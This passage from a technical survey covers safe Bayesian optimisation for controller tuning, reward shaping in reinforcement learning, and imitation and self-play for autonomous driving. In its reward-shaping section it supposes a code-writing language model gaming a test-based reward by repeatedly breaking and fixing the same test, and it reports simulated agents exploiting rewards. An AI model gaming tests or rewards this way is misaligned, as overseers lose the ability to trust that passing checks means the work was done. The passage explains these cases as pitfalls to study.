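The method was tested on a high-precision linear robot for inspecting silicon wafers, with three controller gains to tune and a limit on vibration. The priors were learned from earlier data on 20 related tasks, with 400 measurements each. In simulation and on the real robot, the algorithms found good gains faster with the learned priors than without them, and there were no safety violations.

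The algorithms without learned priors had no violations either, so the learned priors only made tuning faster. Those algorithms also used length-scales from the first step, which makes them a strong baseline. The time saved on a new task has to be weighed against the time needed to collect 8,000 measurements from old ones, which Rothfuss and colleagues did with a slow, conservative version of SafeOpt. A factory that has already tuned many similar robots would not need to collect extra measurements.

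All the earlier measurements were safe, as was the training data for the skill prior PARROT. The wafer robot probably avoided PARROT's trouble with unsafe actions because a Gaussian process becomes less certain farther from its data, and the SafeOpt rule excludes settings where the model is too uncertain. However, Rothfuss and colleagues warn that their method may fail to ensure safety if the new task differs from the old ones or if there is too little earlier data.

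Castell Blasco and Bouton (2026), in *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, borrow measurements more directly. They tune mobile-network antennas, which must keep enough users covered and can take up to a day to test at each setting. To tune an antenna's tilt, their algorithm finds the antenna that responded most similarly to changes in beam width, then adds ten data points from that antenna's tilt model to the new one. In simulations, this made the early part of the search more efficient. Castell Blasco and Bouton note that a poorly matched antenna may reduce the benefit. It could presumably also make the model overconfident about coverage, since the borrowed data help decide which settings count as safe.

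### The guarantee and the version people use

SafeOpt is appealing partly because it comes with a proof of safety. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* gives one version, in which the whole search is free of unsafe trials with a probability the user chooses, such as 99%. The proof requires a particular formula for β that often gives values too cautious for practical use. The drone experiment used a constant β instead, which, according to the paper, roughly limits the chance of failure on each trial rather than over the whole search.

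That difference can be large. With β at 2 and a correct model, a setting at the edge of the allowed region has a 2.3% chance of being unsafe. Thirty independent trials at the edge would have about a 50% chance of including at least one violation. Real searches have a lower chance because many trials are well inside the region and each measurement improves the model.

In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), Fiedler, Menn and colleagues measured the harm the shortcut can cause. They generated a random performance curve and ran SafeOpt on it 10,000 times with noisy measurements. The model had the correct kernel and length-scale, so only β changed.

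| How β was chosen | Runs with a safety violation, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Constant, 2 | 2,862 |
| Formula, with the correct norm | 0 |
| Formula, with the norm set too low, at 2.5 | 1,338 |

The norm in the table measures how large and how wiggly the performance curve is, relative to the size and smoothness built into the kernel. The formula for β adds a term for measurement noise to an upper limit on this norm. Fiedler and colleagues generated their curves with a norm of 10, so a valid β had to be more than 10. In the earlier example with one measurement, a β of 10 would shrink the first move from 0.47 length-scales to 0.10, so the guarantee slows tuning considerably.

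These failure rates come from one curve and shouldn't be read as rates for real robots. In a related test on 100 random curves, the true curve fell outside the model's margins in 27% of data sets on average, but the standard deviation between curves was 39 percentage points. Still, the experiment shows that a correct length-scale is not enough to make the practical version safe.

Fiedler and colleagues argue that the deeper problem is the norm, because engineers have no way to work out a limit on it from what they know about a machine. Guessing high is no solution, since the allowed region may then never grow. They propose an algorithm called LoSBO, which ignores the Gaussian process when deciding what is safe. After measuring performance y at one setting, it allows any setting at distance d for which

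y − E − L·d ≥ h

where E is the largest possible measurement error and L is the steepest slope that the performance curve can have. If both limits are correct, every trial is safe with certainty. The Gaussian process still guides the search, so an engineer can adjust β and the length-scale for speed without affecting safety.

The original SafeOpt also used a slope limit, which Berkenkamp and colleagues dropped because it was one more number to tune. LoSBO requires it, and the limit has the same trade-off as the length-scale. The curve cos(πx/1.2) has a maximum slope of 2.62, so after a measurement of 1 at x = 0, LoSBO with that limit would allow a move to x = 0.38. If an engineer assumed a maximum slope of 1, LoSBO would allow a move to x = 1.0, well into the unsafe region. The advantage of a slope limit is that engineers can interpret it, and they may know how sharply a machine responds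 to a change in its gains.

### Replies since the critique

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that the maximum slope is as hard to estimate as the norm. It instead estimates the norm from data, as *PACSBO* (2024) had done, and proves a safety guarantee for the resulting algorithm. Fiedler and colleagues had already raised the problem that the measurements used to estimate a slope must themselves be safe, and this problem seems to apply to the norm too.

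Other methods keep the slope limit, and *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) extends it to vehicles with several safety constraints at once. A third group replaces the formula for β. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) and *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) derive new margins and prove that using them is safe, but both methods still need a set of safe settings to start from.

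In *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026), the algorithm instead adjusts its margin during the search. The user sets an acceptable rate of violations, and the algorithm becomes stricter whenever the actual rate is too high. At an acceptable rate of 5%, a search of 200 trials could include ten violations. That may be acceptable if a violation briefly reduces signal quality, but not if it breaks a drone.

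Practice has changed less than theory. In *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), who include Schoellig from the drone experiments and Menn from the critique, report that most practical applications still set β to a constant such as 2 or 3. They accept that such constants often invalidate the guarantee but say the resulting behaviour can still be usefully cautious. They also cite a 2019 study that reported safety violations caused by wrong values for the model's parameters, and note that it isn't always clear how to choose these values when the performance curve is truly unknown. For the slope limit, they suggest a sensitivity analysis or an estimate from a simulator. If the simulator responded more gently than the real machine, the estimated limit would be too low and the rule would allow unsafe trials.

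## Extra rewards that guide an agent towards its goal

An agent rewarded only for finishing its task may go a long time without any reward, unlike an engineer tuning a drone, who gets a score after every flight, even a bad one.

*Learning Reach-Avoid Task with Reinforcement Learning* (Weihing and Eivazi, 2026) calculates how long this can last for a simulated arm that had to reach a one-centimetre target. An arm moving at random succeeded in 0.006% of attempts, so it needed about 2 million steps on average to earn its first reward. It also hit itself in 30% of attempts, or roughly 5,000 collisions before that first reward. Agents that had only this reward never learned the task.

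Reward shaping gives the agent something to learn from much earlier. The reward that worked best on this task was exp(−20d) at every step, where d is the distance to the target in metres. The reward is 0.14 at ten centimetres, 0.37 at five and 0.82 at one, so even a small movement of the arm towards the target raises it. The best agent reached the target in 96% of attempts and hit itself in 2%.

This suggests that shaping should improve safety, since it replaces a long period of random movement with purposeful practice. But the agent may pursue the extra reward at the expense of the task.

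### The bicycle that rode in circles

In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to their report, as quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

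Klassen uses a short track to explain the problem. The agent loses 1 point for every step and gets 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each step forward. The agent now gains 2 points when it steps forward and still loses 1 when it steps back, so it gains 1 point by going forward and back. With no time limit, it can earn more by doing this forever than by reaching the goal. The designer can fix this by taking away 3 points whenever the agent steps back. The agent then loses 2 points by going forward and back, as it did before the bonus.

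A language model learning to write code could have the same problem. If it earned a point whenever a failing test started to pass, and lost nothing when a passing test broke, it could keep earning points by repeatedly breaking and fixing the same test.

### What the theorem guarantees

Ng, Harada and Russell turned the remedy into a general theorem in 1999. The designer chooses a potential Φ, which gives each situation a number that is higher for more promising situations. The extra reward for moving from situation s to situation s′ is

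F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ again discounts later rewards. The theorem states that adding F to the task's reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, whatever potential the designer picks.

The reason is that the extra rewards cancel out over a run. For three steps, with each reward discounted by the time it arrives, they add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

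Every potential between the first and last states appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so these terms cancel (a telescoping sum). The guarantee requires the potential to be zero wherever a run can end, which leaves only −Φ(s₀). This depends only on where the agent started, so shaping adds the same amount to every policy's score and cannot change which policy is best.

The guarantee compares policies by their total reward over whole runs. An agent that is still learning doesn't know these totals, and the reward for the next step may influence it much more. So the theorem doesn't cover how quickly the agent learns or how much damage it does while learning. Shaping also preserves any fault in the task's own reward. If that reward doesn't penalize collisions, shaping won't make the best policy avoid them.

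Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that, for several RL algorithms, an agent with this kind of shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped agent whose initial value estimates already include the potential. The potential is therefore a prior and, like the length-scale in SafeOpt, it helps if it is accurate and can mislead the learner if it is not. The ideal potential would be the true value of each situation, but *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) notes that knowing it requires solving the task first. Designers usually use something rougher, such as the distance to the goal.

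### Why a step into lava can look attractive

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested what shaping does during learning. They did 160 training runs of 3 million steps each on two grid tasks, and registered their conditions, measures and tests before each experiment. The agent had to cross a 9 × 9 grid from one corner to the opposite corner. In one task, a wall with a single opening blocked the way. In the other, a line of lava with a single opening did, and stepping into the lava ended the attempt with no reward. The agent had no memory and could see only 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 cells.

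The two main potentials rise from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. The straight-line potential is −d/D, where d is the straight-line distance to the goal and D is that distance at the start, about 8.5 cells. The shortest-path potential uses the same formula, but with distance measured along the shortest route around walls and lava.

A run can end in lava, so the potential there has to be zero, the same as at the goal. Suppose the agent is halfway to the goal, where the straight-line potential is −0.5, and γ is 0.99. If it steps into lava, its extra reward is

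0.99 × 0 − (−0.5) = +0.5

A step straight towards the goal raises the potential only from −0.5 to about −0.38, so the extra reward is

0.99 × (−0.38) − (−0.5) ≈ +0.12

The fatal step therefore earns about four times as much immediately as the best step forward. From the halfway point, the discounted extra rewards add up to 0.5 on any route that ends in lava or at the goal, and stepping into lava collects them all in one step. Reaching the goal is still better over the whole run because it also earns the task's own reward, which is about 0.94 for a run of 20 steps. But an agent early in training has rarely reached the goal, so it has little reason to expect that reward.

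Khabibullaev and Dandekar predicted from this that shaping would increase deaths early in training.

### Faster learning and more deaths

The table gives the results on the lava task, with ten training runs per row. The third column is the average success rate over the whole of training, so faster learners score higher. The last column is the share of trips through the grid that ended in lava during the first 500,000 steps.

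| Extra reward | View | Average success | Final success | Early lava deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 × 7 | 56% | 76% | 22.5% |
| Straight-line potential | 7 × 7 | 45% | 61% | 53.3% |
| Shortest-path potential | 7 × 7 | 84% | 93% | 28.9% |
| One-sided bonus | 7 × 7 | 0% | 0% | 7.7% |
| None | 5 × 5 | 44% | 71% | 18.7% |
| Straight-line potential | 5 × 5 | 45% | 71% | 58.2% |
| Shortest-path potential | 5 × 5 | 79% | 89% | 43.0% |

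The straight-line potential did not speed up learning, and it more than doubled early deaths. It ignores the lava, so it often draws the agent towards the barrier instead of the opening. The shortest-path potential did speed up learning. The evidence is borderline with the larger view (p = 0.0499) and stronger with the smaller one (p = 0.007).

The shortest-path results matter most for how speed relates to safety, because only this potential produced a real speedup. Early deaths also increased. The rise was about six percentage points with the larger view, which could be chance, but the death rate more than doubled with the smaller view. Khabibullaev and Dandekar had predicted the direction of these changes but had not registered a test of death rates in advance, so they treat the comparisons as exploratory.

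Shorter training probably doesn't make up for these deaths, because the steps it saves are again mostly the later, safer ones. Without shaping, 61% of runs ended in lava during the first 50,000 steps, but after about 100,000 steps most failed runs ended because the agent couldn't find the opening in time. The death rates may understate the harm, since runs that end early leave time for more runs within the same 500,000 steps.

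The finished agents look safer. With the larger view, agents with the shortest-path potential succeeded in 93% of final tests and ran out of time before crossing the lava line in another 6%. At most about 1% of their tests therefore ended in death, compared with 1.8% for agents without shaping. With the straight-line potential, about 16% of tests ended in neither success nor a timeout before the lava line, and some of those failures may be deaths. So the shortest-path potential made training more dangerous without making the finished agent noticeably more dangerous.

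### Attempts to repair the reward

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried to repair the straight-line potential by lowering it another 0.118 in cells next to lava, as a warning. This made no clear difference to learning, and early deaths were 56.3% instead of 53.3%. The reason may be that, under the formula, the agent loses about 0.118 when it enters a cell beside the lava but gets it back when it leaves, even by stepping into the lava. Halfway to the goal, the fatal step now earns about 0.62 instead of 0.5. The opening is also in the line of lava, so the lower potential there discourages the agent from using the only safe way across.

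A designer can also add a constant to the potential. This barely affects which policy is optimal, but it can still affect learning, because the benefit of shaping depends on the agent's initial value estimates and the task's own rewards (Müller and Kudenko, 2025, *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*). Suppose the designer adds 1 to the straight-line potential everywhere except where runs end. The halfway step into lava then earns −0.5, while a step forward still earns about +0.11. But the last step into the goal also loses 1, which cancels nearly all of the task's reward.

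Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested such a shift with the shortest-path potential, but only on the task without lava, so it is unclear whether the shift would prevent deaths. They were trying to fix a different problem, which was that with the smaller view, three of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential never learned to get past the wall, although every run without shaping did. The agents went round in loops until time ran out. One suspected cause was that a negative potential gives the agent a small reward for every step, even if it stays where it is. The shift turns this reward into a penalty, but two of ten runs still failed. The cause is unknown, but evidently even a potential that accounts for obstacles can make learning worse.

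The one-sided bonus repeats the bicycle mistake. It rewards any reduction in the straight-line distance and takes nothing away when the agent retreats. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells takes six actions, including the turns, and earns up to about 0.118 each time. Repeated forever, that is worth

0.118 / (1 − 0.99⁶) ≈ 2.0

after discounting, which is comparable to what the agent would earn by reaching the goal. None of the 20 runs with this bonus learned either task, and the agents went round in loops in almost every test. On the lava task they also had by far the fewest early deaths, probably because an agent that loops in one place seldom gets near the lava. Someone who looked only at the training accidents would have chosen this reward.

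The experiments used small tasks and one algorithm with one set of parameters. They are good evidence that learning can be unsafe even when the extra rewards leave the optimal policy unchanged, but the size of the effect could be very different on a robot.

### Robots that learn to crash

The incentive to end a run early also occurs in robotics. When Weihing and Eivazi added a large penalty for acceleration, their robot arm learned to collide immediately, because a collision ended the run and stopped the penalties. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026) describes a mobile robot whose designers avoided step rewards between −1 and 0 because a robot penalized at every step can lose less reward by crashing than by continuing.

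A large penalty for collisions can hinder learning. The designers of the mobile robot found that penalising collisions mainly hampered exploration and did not produce better final policies. According to *Trajectory First* (2025), a robot learns unsafe behaviour if the collision penalty is too low and avoids all contact if it is too high. In the paper's button-pressing task, agents trained by an existing method with a very high penalty never touched the button.

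Weihing and Eivazi also compared two shaped rewards on a version of their task with an obstacle: the exponential reward, and one that increased linearly as the arm approached the target, with a bonus for reaching it. With the linear reward, the arm learned slightly more slowly, but once trained it had 1.5% fewer self-collisions and 1% fewer collisions with the obstacle. The best arm hit itself in 2.7% of attempts and the obstacle in 4.8%, so these differences are meaningful if they are percentage points.

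Shaping made a simulated running humanoid more stable. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) gave it extra rewards for an upright body, a certain height and well-aligned joints. Without them, the robot learned to run with its legs turned inwards. This probably helped it stay upright early in training, but the habit persisted, and it often failed during fast turns. The extra rewards corrected the gait both in potential-based form and when given directly at every step.

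The potential-based form sped up learning only marginally. Its main advantage was that it worked over a much wider range of weights, so the designers didn't have to choose them so carefully. When they increased the weight of a direct reward, the robot pursued that reward at the expense of running well. A direct reward for staying upright was especially harmful because a runner has to lean. However, Jeon and colleagues left the discount factor out of the shaping formula because it made training unstable, so the guarantee technically no longer holds.

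### Learned measures of progress

Shaping can greatly reduce the practice a physical robot needs. In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) used more than 3,400 hours of video to train a model that estimates how far a task has progressed. They adapted it to a new task with one demonstration and used its estimates as the potential. The robot's success rate rose from almost zero to 95% in about 150 attempts, which took roughly an hour. With so little practice, a robot has few opportunities to break anything, but the success rate doesn't show what happened in the failed attempts.

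A learned potential can be wrong in situations unlike its training data, and an agent may then seek out those situations for the reward. To prevent this, Tan and colleagues compare two estimates of progress, one measured from the start of the task and one from the goal. The estimates tend to disagree in unfamiliar situations, so the method gives them less weight when they disagree. This is similar in purpose to SAVED's check that the robot ends each plan near familiar states.

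Another weakness of progress estimates is that they may stay high after a wrong move, as Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dream2Reward*. A gripper that has just pushed a cup past its shelf may look closer to finishing than one that has not yet picked the cup up. Their method instead compares each movement with the change predicted from successful demonstrations, so it penalises overshooting and moving in the wrong direction. They report less exploitation of the reward and better performance, including on a real robot.

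The policy-invariance theorem assumes that the potential does not change during training. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) notes that many current systems revise their guidance as the agent learns, so designers need to check whether the theorem still applies.

### When the optimum needs to change

A designer who wants a safer robot may not want the guarantee. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, Hao (2026) trained a simulated arm to reach past two pillars that it could not see. The pillars stayed in roughly the same places, so the arm could learn their positions from experience. The shortest collision-free path passes right beside a pillar, and with a penalty only for collisions, the arm learned to keep an average clearance of just 9.6 millimetres.

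Hao then added a penalty for coming within eight centimetres of a pillar. For a clearance of c centimetres, it is

1.5 × ((8 − c) / 8)²

at every step, or about 0.38 at four centimetres and 1.15 at one. The arm never gets this back by moving away, so the penalty is not potential-based and it changes the optimal path. Despite the "potential field" in the title, the theorem does not apply. If Hao had put the same penalty into potential-based form, the best path would still have been the one beside the pillar.

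With the new penalty, the average clearance rose to 47.9 millimetres. Collisions in tests during training stopped for good after a median of 15,000 steps, compared with about 127,500 without the new penalty. The wider clearance also protected the arm from changes it could not detect. When Hao increased the pillars' radius from 3 to 5.5 centimetres, the arm still reached its target without a collision in 89% of attempts, but in fewer than 10% without the new penalty. Multiplying the penalty for collisions by 50 was much less effective, and only two of ten agents trained that way succeeded in at least half their attempts with the largest pillars.

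This reward also includes a one-sided bonus for progress, like the one that made the bicycle go round in circles. The bonus did no visible harm here, probably because each step carries a penalty about as large as the biggest bonus a step can earn. Moving back and forth takes two steps and earns at most one bonus, so it lowers the arm's total reward.

The version with the proximity penalty was safer, but it did not learn the task faster. At most checkpoints, the two versions reached the target without a collision at similar rates. At the end of training, the version with the penalty took paths about 19% longer and reached its target in 93.5% of attempts, with or without a collision, compared with 99% for the version without it.

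## Human driving data and simulated self-play

A designer can write a penalty for coming within eight centimetres of a pillar, but good driving is much harder to put into a reward because so much of it depends on what other drivers expect. Copying human drivers avoids this difficulty and quickly produces a working policy. Self-play, in which copies of one policy drive together in a fast simulator and learn from the results, is also quick. It needs a lot of computation but no human driving data. Engineers can also combine the two methods.

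In all three cases, the policy learns from recordings or in a simulator, so nobody gets hurt during training. Safety therefore depends on how the finished policy drives among people.

### Why copied driving fails in rare situations

A cloned policy's errors lead it away from its data and into more errors, so the damage grows faster than the length of the drive. Suppose a policy makes an error on 0.1% of steps while it is on familiar ground, and each step lasts a tenth of a second. If it recovered from every error at once, it would average 0.1 errors in a ten-second drive and 0.2 in a twenty-second one. At the other extreme, it never recovers, and gets every step wrong after its first error. The expected number of errors in T steps is then

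Σ (1 − 0.999ᵗ), summed over t from 1 to T

This comes to 4.9 errors in ten seconds and 18.8 in twenty, so doubling the length of the drive nearly quadruples the errors. Real policies fall in between. Recording more ordinary driving lowers the error rate, but the policy learns little about recovery from it, because good drivers seldom get into situations that require it.

Near-accidents are also hard to copy because a small change in the situation can change which action is safe. *Reinforcement Learning based Control of Imitative Policies for Near-Accident Driving* (Cao, Bıyık et al., 2020) gives the example of a car turning left while a truck hides an oncoming vehicle. The car can go ahead if that vehicle is slowing down but has to stop if it is going slightly faster. Learned policies tend to choose similar actions in similar situations, so they handle such abrupt changes badly unless the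 data closely cover the situations on both sides of the change. Cao and colleagues trained separate timid and aggressive driving policies by imitation, then used RL to switch between them. In simulated near-accidents, this was safer and more efficient than imitation alone.

### Adding a reward to imitation

At Waymo, a self-driving car company, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) had over 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco to learn from. In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, they trained a policy π to maximise

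E[Σ γᵗ·R(sₜ, aₜ)] + λ · E_D[log π(a | s)]

The first part is the usual discounted reward, which the policy earns by driving in a simulator. The second part, weighted by λ, is behavioural cloning, which grows as the policy gives more probability to the action a that a human took in situation s. It is averaged over only the human data D, so in situations missing from that data, the policy has to rely mainly on the reward.

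Because the car learns a normal driving style through imitation, the reward only has to cover safety. It is zero while the car stays at least a metre from other vehicles and from the edge of the road. Within that distance, it falls steadily as the car approaches another vehicle, reaching −1 at contact. It also falls as the car approaches the road edge, reaching −1 at the edge and −2 a metre beyond it. This graded reward led to fewer failures than one that penalised only collisions and leaving the road.

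The table shows how often each method failed, meaning the car hit something or left the road during a ten-second scene. All four policies trained on the hardest 10% of scenes, about 400,000 clips. A classifier selected these by predicting where one of Waymo's planners would crash or nearly crash. In closed-loop imitation, the policy trains in the simulator and learns to make whole drives resemble human ones, which reduces the build-up of errors.

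| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered, relative to the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| RL only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Cloning and RL | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest scenes, the combination failed 38% less often than closed-loop imitation and 55% less often than cloning. Across all scenes, closed-loop imitation did slightly better than the combination, though the difference was within the spread between runs. The reward therefore helped most where human examples were scarce.

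The combined policy also drove a shorter distance, which gives a car fewer chances to hit something in ten seconds. Slower driving can't fully explain its lower failure rate, because the policy trained only with RL was even slower and failed more. When Lu and colleagues added a small reward for progress, the car covered much more of the route without a major loss of safety.

The reward also reduced the need for human data. When the training set was cut to 40,000 clips, cloning failed on 7.66% of the hardest scenes and the combination failed on 3.61%. The combination's failure rate was no higher than that of closed-loop imitation trained on ten times as many clips.

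### Conventions that only copies share

Self-play isn't limited to situations that human drivers recorded. The policy starts by driving at random, so it gets into many kinds of trouble early in training and has to learn to recover. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner et al., 2025) describes the largest demonstration, which uses GIGAFLOW, a simulator built at Apple. One training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics chips.

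The weakness of self-play is that a policy learns to drive among copies of itself. In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) point out that nothing in self-play favors one side of the road over the other. Copies may also drive much closer together than human reaction times allow, because they all respond in the same way.

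A small invented game shows why more training may not help. Two cars meet on a narrow road and both must swerve. If both swerve to their own right, or both to their own left, they pass safely and score 1. Otherwise they crash and score −1. A policy that swerves right with probability p has an average score against its own copy of

p² + (1 − p)² − 2p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²

Suppose two cars meet head-on and the driving policy swerves right with probability p and left otherwise. The score is 1 if the cars pass safely and −1 if they crash. When the policy plays against a copy of itself, its average score is (2p − 1)², which reaches its maximum of 1 if the policy always swerves right or always swerves left. Against people who always swerve right, the average score is 2p − 1, so a policy that always swerves left crashes every time, even though it never crashes into a copy of itself. Further self-play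 won't correct this policy, because it already has a perfect score there.

### GIGAFLOW's nine reward terms

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues built many human expectations into the reward. Its nine terms cover reaching goals, collisions, leaving the road, uncomfortable acceleration, lane position and direction, forward speed, reversing, crossing a stop line at a red light, and time taken.

The copies also differ from one another. Each simulated driver has its own random weights for the reward terms, so some are cautious, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic. Each driver knows only its own weights. Up to 5% of drivers occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% sometimes brake sharply for no reason. A policy that relied on other drivers to cooperate would do badly in this traffic.

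Such a reward needs careful design. Discounting reduces the value of rewards that come after a long wait, so a driver might earn more by running a red light than by waiting for green. The team limited red lights to ten seconds during training, so that drivers with a strong penalty for running them never had this incentive. They also switched off the time penalty for stationary cars.

The finished policy set records on three driving benchmarks. On one that uses scenes from real recordings, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and the team judged only five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. When it drove among copies of itself, all set to prioritise safety, it averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. For reference, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues mention that American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, but the figures are not really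 comparable because the human drivers shared the road with strangers.

Researchers disagree about how much engineering this took. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call their reward minimalistic. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) describes the reward's nine terms as individually tuned, and this way of designing rewards as laborious and brittle.

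*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026), an attempt to reproduce GIGAFLOW, gives some support to the second view. The team trained policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with a similar reward. The stop line at a red light covered only a car's own lane, so some cars avoided the penalty by going around the line through the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 violations the team inspected. Most of the others arose because the training and test simulators define running a red light differently.

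The team also set up 63 scenes in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if neither slowed down. There were no collisions, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way. When the team hid the line that tells side-road traffic to yield, behaviour changed in only one scene. The copies had evidently learned to avoid each other reliably while mostly ignoring the rule human drivers would expect them to follow.

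Scale may explain part of the gap. The better-studied of the two Tartu policies had 57 years of simulated driving, and its network was a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's. GIGAFLOW had very few red-light violations, with a penalty that seems to be much the same as Tartu's. But the Tartu reward contained nothing about yielding, and Sisask and colleagues say they have not yet found a general way to compute whether a car has yielded, which they would need in order to reward it.

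### Half an hour of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues take the conventions from data instead. Their reward is +1 for reaching the destination, −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and nothing else. They first clone a policy τ from 200 human driving clips of nine seconds each, or 30 minutes in total. They then freeze τ, which they call the anchor, and train a new policy π from scratch through self-play. Training minimises

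L(π) + λ · E[KL(τ ‖ π)]

where L is the ordinary RL loss and λ is 0.075. The KL penalty here has the two policies in the opposite order from the usual one in language-model training, so it is large when the new policy almost never does something that the human-like policy often does.

Suppose the anchor swerves right 90% of the time on the narrow road. A policy that swerves right 99% of the time has a divergence of 0.14, and one that swerves left 99% of the time has a divergence of 3.82. Multiplying these divergences by 0.075 gives penalties of about 0.01 and 0.29. Both policies score 0.96 against copies of themselves, so even this light penalty is enough to rank the right-swerving policy higher.

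Waymo's imitation term applies to situations in the human data, whereas this penalty applies wherever the new policy goes, including unfamiliar situations where the anchor's predictions are only guesses. The anchor also drives poorly on its own. It reached its destination without colliding or leaving the road in 37% of test scenes, compared with 97% for the policy trained with it. It is still useful because the learner can improve on it, as with the mediocre teacher in the helicopter experiments.

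Training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card and covered about 63 years of driving. The table gives results on 10,000 new scenes, in which the policy drove one car and all other traffic followed its recorded path. The car counts as at fault in a collision if the other vehicle was in front and the car was moving towards it. The last two rows are for SMART, an imitation model with extra closed-loop training.

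| Method | Human driving data | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Imitation | 30 minutes | 17.9% | 12.5% | 16.8% |
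| Imitation | 52 days | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

With 30 minutes of data, the anchor cut the at-fault collision rate to a third of the rate for self-play alone and less than half the rate for imitation on the full dataset. The remaining collisions were also milder. The car's speed changed by more than 15 miles per hour in 2.0% of them, compared with 23.3% of collisions under self-play alone. The risk of serious injury rises substantially for changes larger than that.

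### What the anchor made worse

With only ten minutes of data, total collisions rose from 2.7% to 3.9%. Cars also left the road about twice as often as in self-play alone, whatever the amount of data. With the 30-minute anchor, the car reached its destination without incident in 96.8% of scenes, compared with 96.7% for self-play alone. The anchor therefore changed the kinds of incidents that occurred but hardly changed their overall frequency. This is an improvement if leaving the road means clipping a kerb, but much less of one if there is a pedestrian on the pavement.

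The earlier experiment by Cornelisse and Vinitsky, also with 30 minutes of data, had the same pattern. Collisions with replayed traffic fell from 27.3% to 14.65%, while departures from the road rose from 7.0% to 9.25%. One possible cause of the increase is error introduced by converting human driving into the simulator's limited set of actions. When the 2026 team replayed its converted recordings, the car left the road in 1.2% of scenes, close to the rate for the anchored policies. The policy may be learning some of these conversion errors from the anchor.

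The 30-minute figure also leaves out some of the human data. Self-play used road layouts, starting positions and destinations from as many as 50,000 recorded scenes, or 125 hours of traffic. This information is easier to collect than good demonstrations, but it matters a lot. With only ten scenes to practise in, the policy with the 30-minute anchor had an at-fault collision rate of 14%.

### Traffic that cannot react

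Replayed traffic tests whether a policy can handle the paths people actually took. But the recorded drivers do not react to the policy's actions, which can bias the results in either direction.

Testing against replayed traffic can make a cautious policy look worse, because a replayed car drives straight into a slower car in front of it, where a person would usually brake. Cars trained with the human-data anchor took 64 steps on average to finish a scene, compared with 38 for self-play alone. Collisions that were not the policy's fault rose from 0.6% for self-play alone to 2.5% with ten minutes of human data and 1.3% with 30 minutes. Most of the rise in total collisions with the ten-minute anchor may therefore come from the test. In Waymo's study, replayed vehicles hitting the policy's car accounted for 15 of 40 sampled failures of the combined policy, compared with 6 of 40 for closed-loop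 imitation.

Replay can also make a policy look better than it is at dealing with drivers who respond to it. When Cornelisse and colleagues trained policies directly against replayed traffic, the at-fault collision rate in that traffic fell to 0.2–0.3%, lower than anything in the table. The same policies had rates of 0.8–1.2% when driving among copies of themselves, which, unlike replayed traffic, react to other cars.

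Another test used simple rule-based drivers that slow down to keep a safe gap. On the 200 hardest scenes, the 30-minute anchor reduced at-fault collisions from 4.9% to 2.6% with replayed traffic, but only from 3.8% to 2.8% with the reacting drivers. With the three-hour anchor, the rate among reacting drivers was 3.6%, close to the 3.8% with no anchor. The benefit seems to be smaller when traffic can react, and in this test it could be due to chance. The rule-based drivers are also not much like people, since they follow the centre of their lane and adjust only their speed.

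It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from human conventions and how much from driving more slowly. The reward for self-play alone had no speed limit and no penalty for harsh acceleration, and discounting favours early arrival. With a discount factor of 0.99, arriving at step 38 instead of step 64 makes the reward worth 30% more. A speed limit might have prevented some at-fault collisions without any human data. A policy trained with a fuller reward, like GIGAFLOW's, would have helped to separate the two effects, but the main comparison did not include one.

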